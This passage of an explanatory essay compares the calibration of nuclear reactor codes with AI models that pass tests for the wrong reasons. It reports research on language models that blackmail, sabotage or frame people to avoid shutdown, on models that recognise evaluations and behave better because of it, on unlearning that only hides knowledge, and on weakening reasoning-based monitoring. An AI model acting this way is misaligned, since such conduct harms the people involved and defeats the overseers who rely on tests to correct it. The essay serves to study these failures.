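Estimates of three of the four parameters became much more certain, and their uncertainties generally fell as the team included more points in time. The estimate of the heater power barely improved. Yao and colleagues explain that changes in the other parameters can offset an error in the power, so the temperatures and flows stay similar.

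A ridge also remained between the heat loss and the conductivity of the powder gap, which lies on the path from the hot metal to the cooling water. If more heat escapes to the room and less passes through the gap, the temperatures are much the same. The time history can separate the two only to the extent that their shares of the total change. Heat loss depends on the temperature difference between the loop and the room, and heat removal on the difference between the loop and the cooling water, which entered at about 80 °C. As a rough illustration, with the room at 20 °C, the ratio of these differences is 280/220 = 1.27 when the loop is at 300 °C and 180/120 = 1.5 when it is at 200 °C. The ratio changes by only 18 percent, so even a long cooldown separates the two only weakly.

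Some of the apparent gain from extra time points may also be an artifact. The calculation treats the remaining errors at different times as independent, so uncertainties shrink as readings accumulate, even if each new reading mostly repeats the one before. Yao and colleagues kept only one point in 30 to reduce the problem. Their error term also represents model discrepancy as random scatter around zero. If a code predicts temperatures that are consistently too high or too low, this term cannot account for the error, and the fitted parameters would have to compensate for it.

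In one of two checks on the fitted parameters, Yao and colleagues predicted the temperature at the heater inlet, which they had not used in the fit. The fit brought the prediction closer to the measurements and narrowed its 90 percent interval by up to about 60 percent. This check was only partly independent, because the flow and outlet temperature used in the fit together nearly determine the inlet temperature. Nobody measured the flow in NACIE directly, so the experimenters had calculated it from the heater power and the temperature rise across the heater.

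The other check used a steady state of the same loop, with a different heating power and cooling water entering at 25 °C. Before the fit, the predicted flow was much too high, and the measured value lay outside the 90 percent interval. After the fit, the measured value lay near the middle of the predicted range, with no further adjustment. The colder water changes the balance between heat loss and heat removal, so this check partly tests the ridge. However, it compares only one number, and the pipes, heater and heat exchanger are the same as in the fit. PREMIUM's participants also did well until they changed facilities. Yao and colleagues propose fitting several transients together over a wider range of conditions, and adding measurements that respond more directly to the heater power.

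## AI systems that pass end-to-end tests for the wrong reasons

A multiplier fitted to one reactor test facility can fail in another because it compensates for errors specific to the first. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, consist almost entirely of fitted numbers, called parameters. A network turns an input, such as text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations that use these parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the output matches examples. Developers then judge the network mainly by its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or by its behavior in simulated situations.

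A benchmark score or clean behavioral test is analogous to the PCT in a reactor code, and the internal processes that produce it are analogous to closure relations. This is an argument by analogy, not an established view. Matching one output leaves most combinations of errors unconstrained, and a network has millions or billions of parameters, compared with 36 in TRACE. But networks are also trained on far more data than any reactor code, so the number of parameters alone cannot show that they get their scores for the wrong reasons.

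In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on superficial rules of thumb. A program might, for example, accept any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. That often gives the right answer, but it fails when the first sentence is "the lawyer thanked the judge" and the second is "the judge thanked the lawyer". In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a more general problem, in which models that do equally well on the standard test behave differently under new conditions. More recent studies have examined what networks compute internally and whether safety training carries over to new situations.

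### A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

The closest parallel to a matched reactor test with a wrong closure relation comes from astronomy. Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also pick up the law behind them.

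The researchers simulated solar systems with up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' gravitational pull on one another, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated systems.

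On systems the network had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead than if one assumed that the planet had not moved, and still roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead. This is like a reactor code matching a whole transient rather than just its peak.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of examples for a new task. They gave it the true force at one percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A much simpler method, which looked up the two most similar known points using the true positions, velocities and masses, predicted the forces well.

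A larger trial with 10,000 simulated systems used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The simple method led to the correct law every time.

Missing information could explain some of this failure. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which cancels from the acceleration. It is therefore almost impossible to infer a planet's mass from its orbit, but the simple method received the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in the larger trial by revealing two true forces for every test system. In the trial on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the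 largest on each planet was 1, which makes the mass irrelevant. The predictions were still poor, so missing masses cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers also ran a more general test that did not depend on the force. They made 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of the planet's state (its position, velocity and the masses), fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each, and compared how the copies extrapolated. If the network used the state, the copies should give similar answers for similar states. They often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

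They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets, with ten true forces for each, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The trial was small and the models have since been superseded, so it is much weaker evidence than the main experiment.

Neural networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello nearly always chose a legal next move. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, and the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Similarly, reactor codes in the rod-bundle tests got the total outflow right with the wrong mixture of steam and droplets.

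The incomplete model of the board was still useful. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had not found Newton's law. Part of the problem was how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so at the start of training, neighboring bins had codes no more alike than those of distant bins. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the positions from the trained codes, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Representing distances this badly makes it hard for a network to calculate a force that depends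 on them.

They then trained new networks on positions given as ordinary numbers with random noise added, and varied how many past positions each network could use. To see what the networks represented, they used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The table gives the R² of these estimates.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
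|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity, and the third adds the sun's pull. A network with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

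The networks with the longer history predicted the orbits more accurately, and the formula suggests why. If each position has an independent error of size σ, the first two terms alone give an error of √5 σ, or about 2.2σ, whereas errors tend to average out over a hundred points. A developer who chose between these networks by their prediction score would therefore pick one with a less accurate representation of the force. Similarly, in O'Hagan's heating example, the fit with the least accurate heating rate gave the best prediction of the peak.

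Planets do move in ellipses, so it would be unfair to say that the ellipse-fitting network is right for the wrong reasons. Like an empirical closure relation, it is accurate within its range and doubtful outside it. If a passing star pushes a planet into a new orbit, a network that applies the force law to the last two positions is correct again almost as soon as the star has gone. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix points from the old orbit with points from the new one.

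Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to perform better in unfamiliar conditions, but they call this speculation and did not test it. Their simulation was also simpler than the original, with every planet orbiting a star of the same mass. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it.

### Safety training that fits the test

The researchers in the orbit experiments knew which law to look for, but nobody has an equation for good behavior, so developers of language models depend heavily on behavioral tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to improve the results of one such test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The test places a model in a fictional dilemma, for example as an AI agent that is about to be shut down and has found compromising information about the engineer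 responsible. Its three kinds of scenario tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The table compares this with training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

| Additional training data | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehavior in the test |
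|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets gave equally good results on this test, but not on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a broader range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on the advice data did best overall. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

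This closely resembles a developer adjusting the drag to match a LOFT temperature. The score improves, but the test is no longer evidence about anything else. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data worked because it taught the principles behind good behavior. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training, so changing the subject from the model's own dilemmas to a user's was not enough by itself. But the rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say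 they do not fully understand why their methods work.

Other results are consistent with this. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of Claude's good behavior had also depended on details that should not matter. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Nearly all the earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without software tools. Adding tool descriptions to those chats improved the model's behavior in the test, even though the model did not need the tools for the task. The earlier training had evidently fitted the model to some features of the chats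 as well as to the intended behavior.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) similarly says that, across Anthropic's work as a whole, alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended) often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

D'Amour's problem applies to values as well as predictions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the earlier documents. For example, a hypothetical assistant that refuses to give out a customer's address may be protecting privacy or obeying company policy. Examples of refusals are consistent with both motives, so they do not determine whether the assistant would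 publish the address if the company asked it to.

### Knowledge that is hidden but not removed

In most of these studies a good score did not carry over, which can happen without any errors cancelling. Unlearning is closer to compensation in the strict sense. Developers use it to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check that the model's score on questions about the subject has fallen. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines several unlearning methods using a set of cybersecurity questions and finds that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

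The score cannot distinguish blocked knowledge from missing knowledge, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the network's stored knowledge adds 4 points to the correct answer and a new blocking mechanism subtracts 4. The total is zero, as it would be in a network that had never learned the fact. The difference matters only when something interferes with the blocking, because the network can then produce the answer again.

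### What could serve as a separate-effects test

The force test is a good example of testing a single skill. The network must predict the force, which the full task never requires it to state, so an accurate orbit prediction can't hide an inaccurate force. Like a rod-bundle experiment, though, it is still a small end-to-end test, because several internal processes contribute to the predicted force. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so the result partly reflects how easily the network learns. And a network that passes may not use the skill in the original task.

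RBHT's designers avoided a comparable problem by measuring steam temperatures and droplets during the reflood test itself. The nearest equivalent in AI is to read a network's internal values while it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe these values in words and a second to reconstruct the values from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that in some tests the model had recognized that it was being evaluated but had not said so. The researchers needed to confirm these cases with other methods, and did, because the training rewards descriptions that let the second model reconstruct the values, whether or not they are true.

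Researchers can also intervene by changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output. In preliminary work for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. The researchers could not tell from the score alone whether the model had lost track of the right answer or was withholding it. They identified an internal feature associated with refusal that drew the network's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent, so the information must still have been available.

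An intervention isolates what one component contributes, but a negative result is hard to interpret because another component may compensate for the one that was switched off. The IAEA's warning about changing one parameter at a time therefore applies here too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons (the small units that make up a network) usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Someone who switched off a single neuron and saw no effect could easily conclude, incorrectly, that the neuron had nothing to do with the fact.

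A third kind of test uses a planted flaw. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. It has since built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors. These exercises mainly test the auditors and their tools, much as one checks a thermocouple against a known temperature. They are useful because an audit that finds nothing means little unless one knows how often it would find a flaw that was present. In one such exercise, AI agents that could read the internal descriptions developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better than agents that could not.

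Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30 percent chance of having a serious flaw. An audit detects 80 percent of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it detects accidental flaws at the same rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw to about 8 percent. If accidental flaws are harder to find and the audit detects only 40 percent of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 20 percent. Nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble accidental ones, so the second figure may be closer to the truth.

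### Where the comparison with reactor codes fails

The variables in a reactor code have names and physical meanings, so an engineer can check the liquid fraction against an experiment. A network's internal values are unlabeled and often have no measurement to compare with. Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's law only because they already knew it, which they list as a limitation. Networks also have no conservation laws, so a language model has nothing like the water balance that revealed offsetting errors in the rod-bundle tests.

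How serious this is depends on whether researchers can learn to understand how networks work internally, and they disagree about whether they can. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has similarly moved away from its long-term goal of breaking networks down completely into understandable components.

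Others have become more optimistic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about one percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's neurons and circuits are already its natural building blocks, so researchers can study them directly. Even if that is correct, researchers could know what each part does without knowing whether the whole calculation is sound. Developers can also try to build in some parts from the beginning. Anthropic, for example, has described a way to confine hazardous knowledge to separate modules that can be switched off.

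Tracing a fault to the training data is not easy either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looked for the source of unwanted behavior in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a fictional dilemma. Gemini had learned from answers written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different model removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. The influence seems to have been spread through examples that looked harmless, whereas an engineer can correct a faulty closure relation in one place.

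Training a network end to end is a form of fitting to integral data. A reactor-code developer can fit one closure relation at a time, but in ordinary training all of a network's parameters change together to improve the final output. A good score on new examples of the same kind shows that the network has not merely memorized its training examples, but it doesn't show much about the separate processes inside.

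What counts as an error is also less clear in a network. The closure coefficient in the worked example had a true value, but two networks can represent the same subject differently and both be adequate. A network that lacks Newton's law is therefore defective only if someone wants to use it for more than predicting orbits.

The most troubling difference from a water loop is that a model may recognize a test and behave better because of it. When Anthropic's interpretability team evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model at first showed no misbehavior. The team then subtracted a pattern associated with being evaluated from the model's internal activity, and the rate of misbehavior rose to 8 percent. This change may have other effects, so the rate in normal use is not necessarily 8 percent, but the original zero was clearly not reliable.

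A blind test of a reactor code only requires hiding the result from the analysts. AI developers have to keep the model from knowing that it is being tested, and they can't easily check whether they have succeeded. One way to check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

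### Could enough behavioral testing be sufficient?

AI developers have one advantage over reactor engineers, who cannot test the plant itself. A developer can test the same network that customers will use millions of times. If those tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer may not need to know anything about the network's parts.

The reasoning behind Wilks' formula applies here. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A computer can run that many if it can also judge the answers reliably.

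Some evidence suggests that broad testing works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and excessive flattery. For each problem, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

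So training to improve test scores does not always produce a narrow fix. Using several benchmarks may have helped, because a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all of them, just as errors are less likely to cancel across reactor tests with different sensitivities. But these problems were well known and already had good benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to measure.

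The statistical argument also depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use, and it fails if the model can tell the two apart. People who want to misuse a model look for the rare inputs on which it fails. Even without such people, a model that fails once in a million cases overall might fail most of the time in one rare situation, such as when it has unusual access to a company's computers, and failure could do the most harm there.

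The orbit network predicted unfamiliar orbits almost perfectly, and testing it on a million more would not have revealed its weakness. Vafa and colleagues exposed that weakness by asking about force, which they knew to do because they knew the physics. Testers of a language model's behavior, by contrast, have to guess which questions to ask. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehavior on their test of fictional dilemmas, but they say their audits are not yet good enough to rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
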